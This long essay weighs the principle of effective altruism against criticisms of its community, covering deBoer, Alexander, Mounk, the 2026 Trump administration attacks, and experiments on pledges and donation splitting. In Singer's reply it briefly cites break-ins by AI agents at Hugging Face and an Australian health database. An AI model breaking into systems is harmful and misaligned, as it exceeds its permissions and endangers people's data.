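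Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects to the number of new multimillionaires at Anthropic who are effective altruists or sympathise with them. Jacobin complains more broadly that the movement has become a way for people around the technology industry to fund one another. That criticism doesn't fit the half of the money that goes to global health. It is more plausible for AI safety, where a few funders pay for the training, the conferences and many of the jobs.

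The Trump administration has attacked the movement from the opposite side. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials accuse the movement of spreading "doom" about AI, while the officials' critics say the attacks distract from the public's own worries. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) replies that many members, including some who work on AI safety, don't believe that AI will kill everyone. Berger still supports using evidence to help others as much as possible, but told Smith that the name "has a lot of baggage at this point".

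## Whether the community's record counts against the principle

A donor put off effective altruism by the news about FTX and the quarrels over AI may wonder whether rejecting it means rejecting bed nets too. Freddie deBoer argues in *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0* that people can support bed nets and reject the rest. In his view, the good ideas in effective altruism are shared by everyone who gives to charity, and the ideas peculiar to it are bad.

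### The shell game

The essay starts from the Centre for Effective Altruism's description of its work as finding the world's most pressing problems and the best solutions to them. Nobody who sincerely tries to help others would object to that, so deBoer thinks it is no more a philosophy than "be a good person" is a moral system. Supporters advertise common sense, but a curious reader who looks at the details finds much stranger things, including debates about whether termites have feelings, a proposal to drive carnivores to extinction for the sake of their prey, and a fixation on an AI apocalypse.

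Readers often tell deBoer to ignore the weirdos. He answers that the weirdos are the movement and will decide where it goes next. He also thinks it attracts people who want to be famous for saving the world but have little interest in the dull work of doing good. Any movement can be taken over by a fraudster, but he thinks this one recruits in a way that is bound to produce fraudsters.

The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games* that very few people act on the supposedly obvious part. He describes an effective altruist as someone who sets aside a considered share of their income or works for a charity, thinks about where to give as hard as a hedge fund manager thinks about stocks, and then follows through. He guesses that fewer than a tenth of people do the first, and that fewer than a tenth of those think that hard about where to give, which comes to fewer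 than one person in a hundred. These are guesses, but in the survey of 3,000 American donors only 9 per cent said they gave on the basis of evidence about which charity was more effective.

Alexander compares the community to Alcoholics Anonymous. Many alcoholics want to stop drinking, but only some join a group that makes it easier. He admits he would probably give much less if he hadn't signed the pledge to donate a tenth of his income, because there is always something else to spend the money on. Every year he plans to research charities himself, but in late December he usually gives to whichever one GiveWell ranks first.

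This shows that the community is useful to some people, but deBoer could accept it and still call the idea obvious. A group can help people act on an obvious idea, as Alcoholics Anonymous does. The better reply is that many people don't accept the idea. In experiments, participants often treated the choice of charity as a matter of taste, and many split a gift even when they knew that one charity was far more effective. Even deBoer objects to the view that charitable money for the arts is wasted, and thinks that anyone who would defund libraries to buy mosquito nets has too narrow an idea of a good life. He may be right, but his objections show that the principle has enough content to be disputed.

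The claim that everything distinctive about effective altruism is bad also depends on what you count as distinctive. Alexander points out that if you remove everything in a movement that people agree with, only the controversial parts remain. GiveWell's published comparisons of charities are distinctive too, and deBoer doesn't object to that sort of work. He thinks people could do it without the label, which is a complaint about the community rather than the principle.

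### The tower of assumptions

Alexander had answered an earlier version of deBoer's argument in *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions*. The tower's foundation is the idea behind Singer's pond, that the world is full of suffering and a person's money could relieve more of it than they think. The stranger causes are on the upper floors. A reader who thinks it absurd to worry about predators can go down a floor and oppose factory farming. A reader who also finds animal welfare silly can give a tenth of their income to poor people abroad. Someone who finds that too much, or too far away, can still give something regularly and thoughtfully to poor people at home.

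Rejecting one of effective altruism's specific conclusions doesn't refute the more basic ideas beneath it. Alexander thinks both halves of the sentence "I think AI risk is stupid, so I'm against effective altruism" might be true, but that the second doesn't follow from the first. He is right about bed nets, because the case for them rests on trials, prices and death rates, none of which would change if AI turned out to be harmless.

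Different causes can rely on the same method of reasoning, so if that method leads to an absurd conclusion, such as that we should eliminate carnivores to spare their prey, people have some reason to distrust it elsewhere. How much they should distrust it depends on which assumption led to the absurd conclusion. The proposal about carnivores assumes that the suffering of wild animals matters a great deal, that prey would suffer less without predators (which is doubtful, as deBoer notes, because they would still die of hunger and disease), and that people may rearrange nature on that scale. A donor doesn't have to accept any of these assumptions to buy bed nets.

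Alexander's tower is also mainly about whether to give, while the principle is about where to give. Someone who gives regularly to poor people at home, without asking what the same money would do abroad, has a good habit but isn't following the principle. Critics who accept only that people should give have therefore abandoned more of the principle than the tower metaphor suggests.

### Retreating to the principle

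Alexander's essay ends with an imaginary critic who accuses him of confusing a flawed community with altruism itself to deflect all criticism. Alexander cheerfully admits it and asks whether the critic gives a tenth of their income to the world's poorest people. This doesn't answer the accusation, because a critic who gives nothing can still be right about the community.

A commenter who signs as Alex SL makes the same accusation under the economist John Quiggin's blog post *In defence of effective altruism* (2023), calling effective altruism a motte-and-bailey. In this tactic, a debater makes an ambitious claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the ambitious claim once the challenger has gone. Here the modest claim is that charities should avoid waste, and the ambitious one is that every social question, including questions about people's rights, is a calculation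 of expected value.

The accusation of retreating to a modest claim is fair whenever someone uses that claim to win support for a more ambitious one. Suppose a fundraiser for an AI institute answers doubts about its work by saying that bed nets save lives. The effectiveness of bed nets isn't evidence that the institute's work is effective. But someone who has only defended bed nets isn't retreating when they decline to defend the institute. Critics can make the same mistake in reverse if they show that the institute wasted its money and conclude that GiveWell's estimates are worthless.

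The community may still be relevant to the principle in three ways. Its members' faults might logically refute the principle. Their behaviour might be evidence of what happens when people try to follow it. Or promoting the principle might cause harm by strengthening the community.

### Whether bad adherents refute a claim

Quiggin considers "someone bad asserts p, therefore p is bad" the worst kind of ad hominem argument. He adds that most economic research on welfare and foreign aid assumes the premise of effective altruism. One reader objected that Quiggin was defending a milder view than the movement's. Quiggin's premise is that people who want to help the poor should give them what they most need, which is usually money. An Australian could follow it by helping poor Australians, but under the principle of effective altruism they would also have to consider whether the money would do more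 good in another country.

In a footnote, Quiggin makes an exception for people who present factual evidence, because listeners have to ask whether they are getting all the facts or only the convenient ones. The exception matters for the third premise of the argument for measured giving, because a donor in Boston can't check death rates in Nigeria and has to trust an evaluator. Evidence that GiveWell hid bad results would be a good reason to trust it less. So far its record suggests that it doesn't hide them, since it has published reviews that sharply cut its own earlier estimates. Bankman-Fried's fraud is not evidence about GiveWell's reliability, because no estimate of what nets achieve relied on his word.

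Chappell sets the community aside for similar reasons. He thinks it is misleading to present members' mistakes as a criticism of effective altruism when those mistakes have nothing to do with its core principles. A person deciding how to live needs to know whether some version of the project is worth pursuing, and nobody thinks that person should blindly defer to its current members. Chappell also argues that either critics who want systemic change have evidence suggesting it is a better bet than safer alternatives, in which case the principle favours it, or they have no grounds for preferring it.

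This defence is sound, but it makes the principle very hard to test. If every bad result shows only that somebody failed to do the most good, no result could count against the principle.

Refuting the principle would take an argument about the principle itself, and critics have offered some. Srinivasan discusses MacAskill's visit to a hospital in Addis Ababa for women with fistula, a childbirth injury. He hugged the patients, and they thanked him for coming. He later decided not to give to the hospital's main charitable backer because he could help more people elsewhere, and because it was arbitrary that he had met these women and not others. Srinivasan replies that a person's family and friends are equally arbitrary. An accident can come to matter morally once it is part of someone's life, and she suggests that even a brief hug might be enough.

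This is an argument for partiality, and its strength doesn't depend on how effective altruists behave. It is more convincing for friends than for patients a visitor met once. A hug, like the hospice donor's gratitude, might justify a gift but not a donor's whole charitable budget.

Crary's more basic objection in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* is that talk of doing the "most good" assumes people can rank outcomes from a neutral standpoint, which Crary calls a god's-eye view. Drawing on philosophers such as Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, Crary argues that values are part of the social world and that only people with the right sensitivities can recognise them. On this view, acting rightly means responding justly to the circumstances, sometimes by improving people's well-being and sometimes by giving them what they are owed. When justice comes first, Crary denies that less well-being makes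 the outcome worse.

If this is correct, a ranking of all charities by the good they do is confused. But Crary accepts that helping others to flourish is sometimes the right aim, and a donor with that aim can see, without taking a god's-eye view, that saving four children is better than saving two. The objection is more serious for a donor choosing between nets and, for example, legal help for people a government has wronged.

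### How committed followers behave

The conduct of committed effective altruists could be evidence that ordinary donors should follow a simpler rule, even if the principle is true. "Drive as fast as is safe" is a sensible rule, but if the drivers who tried hardest to follow it kept crashing, everyone else would have a reason to prefer a speed limit.

In *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk argues that the movement's leaders made three errors. They misunderstood psychology when they told idealistic young people to get rich and give the money away, because people who spend years among the rich tend to acquire their habits. They also overestimated their ability to predict the distant future. Mounk cites OpenAI, which effective altruists supported in the hope of making AI safe, but which he thinks now puts competition ahead of safety. Finally, they believed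 their cause was so important that people working for it could ignore ordinary morality.

Mounk illustrates the last error with a story he suspects is exaggerated or untrue. An Oxford graduate student borrowed a classmate's toaster and never returned it. When she found it covered in mould, he explained that he had calculated he would do more good by working on his thesis. Mounk thinks Bankman-Fried could have justified taking his customers' deposits in the same way.

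Bankman-Fried is only one person, so his case is weak evidence that effective altruism makes fraud more likely. Testing that claim would require comparing committed effective altruists with similar people, such as founders of other cryptocurrency companies, and Mounk makes no such comparison. Bankman-Fried's motives are also unclear. One reader of Quiggin's post suggested that Bankman-Fried may have been an ordinary fraudster with no interest in altruism, but could also see how someone might go from taking a well-paid job for charity to stealing for charity. The fraud would show something about where the principle leads only in the second case.

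Still, the danger Mounk describes is plausible enough to justify wariness of anyone who considers their work too important for ordinary rules. It is also a good reason to state openly that donors must not violate rights to do more good. But the danger has little to do with a retired teacher who sends a cheque for nets, since that requires neither a career in finance nor a forecast of the distant future. Mounk himself calls the core of effective altruism, without these errors, "virtually impossible to contest".

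A critic who treats the fraud as a result of trying to do the most good also has to count the successes. GiveWell's staff and many of its donors try to follow the principle too, and GiveWell expects the money it directed up to 2025 to avert more than 430,000 deaths.

Srinivasan noticed something more worrying than one man's crimes. In 2015 effective altruists held a conference at Google's headquarters, and by a journalist's account much of it was about threats to human existence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had estimated that 10⁵² people might live in the future if humanity survives and spreads through space. Suppose this estimate has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that a project lowers the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. Its expected value is then:

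10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

This is about 10²⁰ times the number of people alive today. No project to help living people could match it, and nobody could ever detect such a small change in the risk. Srinivasan worries that a method like this can lead people to exactly the conclusion they want, and people who work with computers may want to conclude that computers are the most important cause in the world.

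The community's record bears on the principle because the principle requires donors to follow the evidence but doesn't specify how much an informed guess counts as evidence. If thoughtful people who try to do the most good tend to choose guesses that favor their own work, donors have some reason to rely on results that other people can check. That reason is weaker when the guesses come from people with no stake in the answer. Such a bias would not show that effective altruists were wrong to worry about AI, because people can have a self-serving motive for a true belief.

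### What promoting the principle might cause

Even if the principle is true and safe to follow, recommending it might bring recruits and respectability to a community that misuses them. Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023) provides the most detailed evidence for this kind of worry. Gleiberman spent four years observing effective altruists online and analysed 4,836 documents, about a quarter of them from three discussion forums.

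Gleiberman concludes that the movement has had two versions from the start, a public-facing one about poverty and donations and a core one about AI and human extinction. The core agenda, she argues, comes from transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Phrases like "doing good" suit both versions, so people who join to fund bed nets can pass through what she calls a funnel and end up working on AI. She cites a 2012 document in which MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers tend to begin with poverty or animals and that arguments about existential risk often convince them later.

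The documents are good evidence that this path exists and that leaders knew about it. They are weaker evidence of deception, because the leaders wrote about it in public. MacAskill's remark is also consistent with people hearing an argument and changing their minds. Gleiberman quotes several leaders complaining that the public wrongly thinks effective altruism is only about poverty, which would be an odd complaint if they wanted to hide its other causes.

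Gleiberman also gave priority to posts by leaders and core members, so we can't tell from the documents how many donors go through the funnel. The share is probably small. About 86,000 people gave through effective giving organisations in 2025, while about 4,900 were closely involved in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes. Even if all 4,900 began as donors, they would make up only about 6 per cent of the total. A few of them may still have a lot of influence over money. Whether the funnel is harmful or beneficial depends on whether the work on AI is worthwhile.

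Another possible harm, according to Crary, is that evaluators linked to effective altruism act as "king-makers" among animal charities, because their ratings attract money to some groups and away from others. Of the eight farm-animal charities that Animal Charity Evaluators recommended for 2019, six mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming and only two focused on replacing it. Crary fears that such reforms may strengthen the industry, but accepts that they may reduce suffering and could even hasten the industry's end. Chappell replies that supporting an institution that causes some suffering can still do the most good if the alternatives are worse or too risky. Neither has evidence of how the ratings affected the industry.

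Alexander proposes judging a movement by what it would do with a little more power than it has now. He uses this test to explain how people can admire the abolition of slavery and still criticise anti-racist campaigners today. By this test, effective altruism's past successes matter only if more support would produce more of them. Alexander thinks it would, because an extra bed net still does almost as much good as it did in 2013. But more support can mean a new donor to GiveWell's programmes, who pays for health care, or a new member of the community, who may go to work on AI.

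Harm of this kind could not make the principle false, only give people who accept it a reason to be careful about how they promote it and whom they promote with it.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026 several heads of AI companies called for slower development of AI, and the Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, describes how the attacks began. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused groups with ties to the movement of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation. The administration argues that these groups' view of AI could make the United States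 fall behind China. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reports that officials also cast effective altruists as the enemy in internet memes.

A week later, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump began to circulate in the White House, Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser accused effective altruists of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and of putting hypothetical future people and possible machine minds ahead of living Americans. The memo names Dario Amodei as one of the movement's builders and mentions Bankman-Fried. Some Democrats dislike the movement too. One Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

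There was criticism from the left as well. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Jacobin complained in November that effective altruists were increasingly funding one another. The main charges have different targets:

| Charge | Target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
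| They put foreigners before citizens | Principle | Giving people equal weight usually sends money abroad |
| They put shrimp before families | Community | The principle leaves open whether animals count |
| They put future people and machine minds before living Americans | Community | The principle doesn't settle whose interests count beyond those of living people |
| They exaggerate the dangers of AI to get it regulated | Community | The principle contains no view about AI |
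| They produced Bankman-Fried | Community, unless the principle led him to fraud | The principle rules out violating rights |
| They think they know best how others should give | Both | Members can be arrogant, but the principle does imply that some gifts are better than others |
| They give the rich an excuse for oligarchy | Community | This concerns why rich people joined |
| They fund one another | Community | This concerns where members' money goes |

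The charge about foreigners raises a real moral question, although the memo's wording is inaccurate. Impartiality gives a foreigner's life the same weight as a citizen's, and the money goes abroad because it does more good there. Someone can reasonably believe that compatriots have a stronger claim, but they would have to say how much stronger. Curi and Caputo don't report any argument in the memo for that belief.

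Most of the other official charges are really about AI policy. Forlini reports that opponents of regulation use attacks on the movement to discredit wider anxiety about AI. But the unpopularity of effective altruists does not make AI any safer, and many other people share their concern. In a poll Forlini cites, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Quiggin's exception applies here too, since some people who warn about AI have a financial interest in an AI company. That is a reason to check their evidence, as it is for investors who say AI is safe.

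Singer (2026) replied in October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*. He credited effective altruists with directing $1.4 billion to charities that GiveWell expected to save more than 340,000 lives, and contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He also said the movement had warned for a decade that AI might not do what people wanted. As proof, he cited recent break-ins by AI agents, including at Hugging Face and at an Australian government health database.

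The lives saved are a good answer to the charge that the movement cares more about shrimp than people. They also support the claim that measured giving works, though they can't show that the community's other spending is wise. The break-ins support the general warning about AI, but they don't show that AI is likely to destroy humanity or that the movement's grants have made it safer. Singer also notes that Trump is unpopular, that most people who know what effective altruism stands for support it, and that its attackers have done less for the poor. These points are weaker because they could all be true and the attackers could still be right about AI.

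Singer also moves between the principle and the community, the kind of switch Alex SL complained about. He describes the movement as people asking a simple question about how to do the most good, then defends its work on AI. The question is hard to object to, but that doesn't make the community's answers correct. Singer does, however, offer separate evidence about AI.

Members of the community mostly replied that critics were judging the whole movement by one part of it. Robinson told the news agency AFP (in a report republished by eNCA) that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", since global health has received much more money for years. Health still received more than AI in 2025. Olvera argued that people were judging the movement by its loudest minority. Those who expect AI to kill everyone may well be a minority, but most of the members who answered the 2024 survey rated AI risk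 a top or near-top priority.

Of the critics, Jacobin separates the principle from the community most clearly. It accepts that the Against Malaria Foundation is a better place to give than many competing organisations. Its biggest objection, it says, is not to the founding principles but to a movement that now cares less about them than about "building a playground and safety net" for a privileged few. Part of the evidence is shaky, because Jacobin's figure for Coefficient's health grants is probably too low. But if the charge is right, effective altruists are failing by their own standard, and a donor who agrees with Jacobin still has good reason to keep buying malaria nets.

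## Effective giving without the community

A donor who shares Jacobin's low opinion of the movement can still follow its principle by looking up GiveWell's figures and sending $12,500 for nets, without meeting an effective altruist. It is less clear how many people would do so if nobody offered them a pledge, a group to join or a list of charities to choose from.

### Why donors might need a group

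Surveys suggest that many people approve of effective giving without practising it. Even Scott Alexander, who defends the movement, thinks he would give much less if he hadn't signed a pledge.

The research on esteem suggests why a group might help. Friends and colleagues rarely know how much good a gift did, so a donor gets little credit for choosing well. In a group that discusses GiveWell's estimates, members can recognise a good choice, and their approval gives each of them another reason to look for the better charity. Organisers already rely on social ties. For example, One for the World (OFTW) recruits pledgers through student chapters and advises each chapter to keep them interested with a weekly newsletter and social events.

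There is little proof that groups make people more generous. Members of giving circles, who donate together, report giving more of their income than similar non-members do, but *Let's Give Together* points out that generous people may be more likely to join and that members may exaggerate how much they give. Surveys of married couples are also inconclusive, since couples who decide together give more than other couples in some surveys and less in others.

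A pledge to give a tenth of one's income may also work partly because it is a percentage, which any charity can ask for. *The impact of timing and type of donation decision on charitable giving* (Chugunova, Nicklisch and Schnapp, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people worked for money and could donate some of it. More people gave, and they gave more, when asked for a share of their future income instead of a fixed sum. Whether they decided before or after the work made no difference. The experiment did not measure how well people chose charities.

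### How many pledgers keep giving

Giving What We Can has records of its members' donations going back to 2009. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, used them to estimate how many people who pledge a tenth of their income for life keep giving. About 59 per cent record a donation in their first year. Whitfield's fitted curve falls to 44 per cent a year later and 32 per cent after three years, then levels off at just under 30 per cent. Those who continue to record donations give a fairly steady amount, about $8,500 a year.

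Pledgers don't have to report their donations, so some without records may still be giving. Whitfield therefore surveyed pledgers who had recorded nothing for 2023. About a tenth replied, and slightly over half of those said they had given. But when Whitfield followed up some who hadn't replied, none reported a specific amount given to highly effective charities that year. Whitfield concluded that only about 5 per cent of the pledgers without records had given. Since 65 per cent of people who had pledged before 2023 recorded nothing that year, roughly 40 per cent of pledgers gave to highly effective charities.

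The share who eventually keep the pledge could be higher, because most people who answered the follow-up said they planned to give later or had no income at the time. It could also be lower, because about a fifth of the recorded money came from regular donations that members had reported once and might since have cancelled. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that pledgers drop out faster than the organisation had previously estimated.

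The Giving Pledge, which is much more famous, also has a poor record. Billionaires who sign it publicly promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity. A study described in Fortune (2025) found that after fifteen years, few had given that much and most were far richer than when they signed.

Members of Giving What We Can, who promise to give away a tenth of their income for life, were probably generous before they joined, so even if they all kept the pledge, that wouldn't show that pledging made them give. Whitfield asked pledgers what they would have given if they had never come across the organisation, and estimated from their answers that it caused about a third of their donations. For the largest donors, the estimate was 14 per cent.

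This makes a large difference to what a pledge is worth. Whitfield expects the average pledger to give about $100,000 by retirement, which is worth about $61,000 today because later gifts count for less. About 77 per cent of the money goes to highly effective charities, and the organisation causes 33 per cent of it:

$61,000 × 0.77 × 0.33 = about $15,500

If all of that went to nets, it would save almost three lives at GiveWell's average cost. But people can't easily tell what they would have done if they had never heard of Giving What We Can, and those who feel they owe it something may be more likely to answer its surveys. Whitfield assumed that the organization had half as much influence on people who didn't reply, and admits having no strong reason for choosing half.

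Selection also makes it hard to learn what would keep people giving. Giving What We Can reports that members who start with a temporary trial pledge stay longer once they take the lifetime one. The trial may have strengthened their commitment or weeded out people who would have quit. A better test would take people ready to pledge and ask a random half to wait a few years.

Overall, the organisation estimates that each dollar it spent in 2025 caused $7 of donations to highly effective charities. Whitfield's estimate for the previous two years was $6, or 90 cents if every doubtful assumption turned out badly. The pledge therefore probably does some good. But someone can sign it online and never go to a meeting, so its success wouldn't show that donors need a community.

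### Splitting a gift between two charities

Effective altruists usually ask donors to abandon a favourite charity for a better one. Caviola and Greene (2023), in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, tested a smaller request. In their first experiment, 895 Americans named their favourite charity and decided how much of $100 to give away and how much to keep. The researchers then carried out the decision of one participant, picked at random. Most participants also read about Deworm the World, a programme that Evidence Action runs, and learned that experts considered it about 100 times as effective as a typical charity. Some of them could give only to one charity or the other, while others could also split their gift evenly:

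| | Without the option to split | With the option to split |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only to their favourite | 82% | 46% |
| Split the gift evenly | | 52% |
| Gave only to the effective charity | 18% | 3% |
| Average amount to the effective charity | $8.23 | $14.51 |

Letting people split their donations between their favourite charity and the effective one raised donations to the effective charity by 76 per cent. It didn't raise the total that people gave, so the extra money came from what their favourite charities would have received. Most of the people who would otherwise have given everything to the effective charity also seem to have split their donations, but the gain from everyone else was larger.

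A donor who splits a gift evenly isn't fully following the principle, since half the money still goes where it does less good. But the split always achieves half the gain of switching completely. If the effective charity is 100 times as good as the favourite, splitting does about 50 times as much good as giving everything to the favourite. If it is three times as good, splitting does twice as much. The Boston donor could put $6,250 towards a wish and spend the rest on nets, saving about one child.

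People don't seem to choose the split just because they like variety. In another experiment, 227 participants chose among three pairs of charities, each containing their favourite and one other. The researchers randomly described one of the other charities as highly effective and another as highly popular, and said neither about the third. The pair with the "effective" charity attracted 56 per cent of participants, and the other two attracted just over 20 per cent each.

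A third experiment suggests that the first part of a gift to a favourite charity matters most to the donor. The 242 participants chose between giving everything to their favourite and various splits. When the favourite's share rose from 10 to 40 per cent, the proportion who chose the split rose from 31 to 46 per cent. Raising the share from 60 to 90 per cent added only 5 percentage points. The hospice donor's gratitude seemed to work the same way.

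The method may not work everywhere. When Caviola and Greene tested a version with participants in India, 42 per cent gave everything to the effective charity even without the option to split, and adding the option didn't increase donations to that charity.

Matching funds made the effect larger. In an experiment with 421 people, the researchers offered to add 5 per cent to a gift made entirely to the favourite charity, 25 per cent to an even split and 50 per cent to a gift made entirely to the effective charity. The average donation to the effective charity rose 55 per cent, from $17.77 to $27.47. The matching cost $3.73 per participant and brought the effective charity an extra $9.70, so a donor who cares only about effectiveness could do more by paying for the match than by giving directly. In a further experiment, 145 people divided their gifts as they liked. About a third were willing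 to have the effective charity's share used to match other people's gifts, and they offered four times as much as the matching required.

### Giving Multiplier

Caviola and Greene put both methods into practice on a website, Giving Multiplier, which opened in November 2020. Over its first fourteen months it raised more than $1.5 million, of which more than $1 million went to effective charities. Donors who allowed the researchers to use their data gave 73 per cent of their money to those charities. These donors reported that 65 per cent of the money went to charities they would not otherwise have supported. The matching fund took in more than it paid out.

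Of these donors, 73 per cent had never heard of the listed charity they chose. This is good evidence that the site reached people outside the movement, though someone can know about effective altruism without knowing every charity it recommends. The site had no control group, so its results can't show how the same people would have given without it. They had also chosen to visit a site about giving more effectively, which may be why they gave a larger share to effective charities than participants in the experiments did.

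The website still works in much the same way. According to Giving Multiplier's *We match donations to the charities of your choice*, it now adds between 9 and 90 per cent to donations, with the highest rates for donors who give most to the effective charity. It also invites people to take a "50/50 Pledge". Visitors don't have to join anything or give up their favourite charity, but the movement helps to pay for the site. The EA Forum's *Giving Multiplier* lists Effective Altruism Funds and Founders Pledge among the site's funders.

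### Evidence in a fundraising letter

Charities could also try to persuade donors by telling them about results. Karlan and Wood (2017), in *The Effect of Effectiveness*, studied a charity that sent each donor one of two letters. Both told the story of one person the charity had helped, and one added scientific evidence of the charity's impact. On average, the evidence changed neither the share of people who gave nor the size of their gifts.

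The average combined opposite reactions. People who had previously made large gifts were more likely to give when they saw the evidence, and gave more, while people who had made small gifts were less likely to give. Karlan and Wood suggest that some donors want to achieve something and others want the warm glow, which statistics spoil. That fits other experiments on donors' motives, although differences between subgroups are more likely than overall results to be due to chance. A charity could use the finding by sending its evidence only to its larger donors.

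The letter also described only one charity, so readers couldn't tell whether its results were unusually good. Letting people compare charities can have a stronger effect. Habib, Hardisty and colleagues (2024), in *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, ran six preregistered experiments on causes that were raising money towards a target, and also analysed more than 10,000 projects on a crowdfunding site. People who saw several causes side by side gave more to the one furthest from its target. When they saw the causes separately, this preference disappeared or reversed. The cause furthest from its target isn't necessarily the most cost-effective, but the result shows that a website can change where people give by showing causes side by side.

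Methods like these don't require anyone to adopt new values, which Schubert and Caviola count as an advantage. Schubert and Caviola also have a more ambitious plan to change values by first recruiting the few people who already find effective altruism attractive. They hope social norms will then gradually shift and draw in others. Under that plan, the community matters most at the beginning, before effective giving is normal.

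### Donors outside the movement

Most of the roughly 86,000 people who gave through effective giving organisations in 2025 probably have little to do with the community. The Centre for Effective Altruism counted fewer than 18,000 people who went beyond looking into the idea that year. Even if all of them gave through these organisations, they would make up only about a fifth of the donors. The comparison is rough because some people consider themselves effective altruists without using the Centre's programmes.

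Donors can also come across the principle without the term "effective altruism." Charity Navigator's list of cost-effective charities, updated in November 2026, doesn't use the term in its title or summary. The summary describes charities that use "evidence and cost-effectiveness" to save and improve lives. A list like this can help people who are still looking for a charity, but is probably less useful to people who visit the site to check on one they have already chosen.

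Governments can apply the same reasoning. Olvera notes that USAID, the American aid agency, began testing some of its programmes against simply giving poor people money. An official doesn't have to join a movement to care whether a programme does more good than cash. But Olvera credits the movement with making cash a standard of comparison, so this is an example of an idea spreading beyond the community rather than arising without it.

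### Whether the idea would be better off without a community

Some members think the community now does the idea more harm than good. If a person's friends, job and funding all come from one movement, they have a lot to lose by deciding that its favourite cause is a mistake. Someone who has just received a grant to work on the dangers of AI, for example, has a strong incentive to keep believing in them. When people in this position agree, it is hard to tell whether they have all examined the evidence, as the movement asks them to, or are following the same few leaders.

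A community also takes on duties to its own members. It may pay for social events and look after people who are struggling, as friends should, but this spending funds more bed nets only if it eventually brings in more money than it costs.

The range of causes may put people off as well. Someone who accepts that some charities do far more good than others may lose interest after learning that the people who say so also study the feelings of insects. Critics who want to end the community would therefore split it up. One movement would try to make ordinary charity more effective, and a separate organisation would look for neglected causes. People would stop calling themselves effective altruists, and employers would advertise jobs to everyone instead of recruiting through the movement's groups.

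Part of this may be happening anyway. Olvera writes that AI safety is becoming a separate movement, and that many people now join it because they worry about AI rather than because of effective altruism.

Defenders of the community reply that it provides things a website can't. Members who trust one another can work together without checking every claim, and people whose friends think it odd to compare charities can find others who don't. Knowing others in the movement are funding safer projects may also make someone more willing to take on one that will probably fail. But trust helps only when people deserve it, and some of the movement's leaders kept trusting Bankman-Fried after his former colleagues had warned them about his character.

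GiveWell's income from donors other than Coefficient more than doubled in 2025, so there is no obvious sign that the community's reputation has driven donors away. GiveWell might have raised more if fewer people associated bed nets with FTX, but nobody knows how much more.

The case against a community is strongest where the same people are one another's friends, employers and funders. It hardly applies to someone who signs a pledge online or reads GiveWell's research. GiveWell is older than the Centre for Effective Altruism, so charity evaluation can begin without a movement. But it needs money to continue, and some of that money comes from people in the movement. The Boston donor would notice little if the conferences stopped, but would struggle to compare a wish with two thousand nets if nobody paid the researchers.
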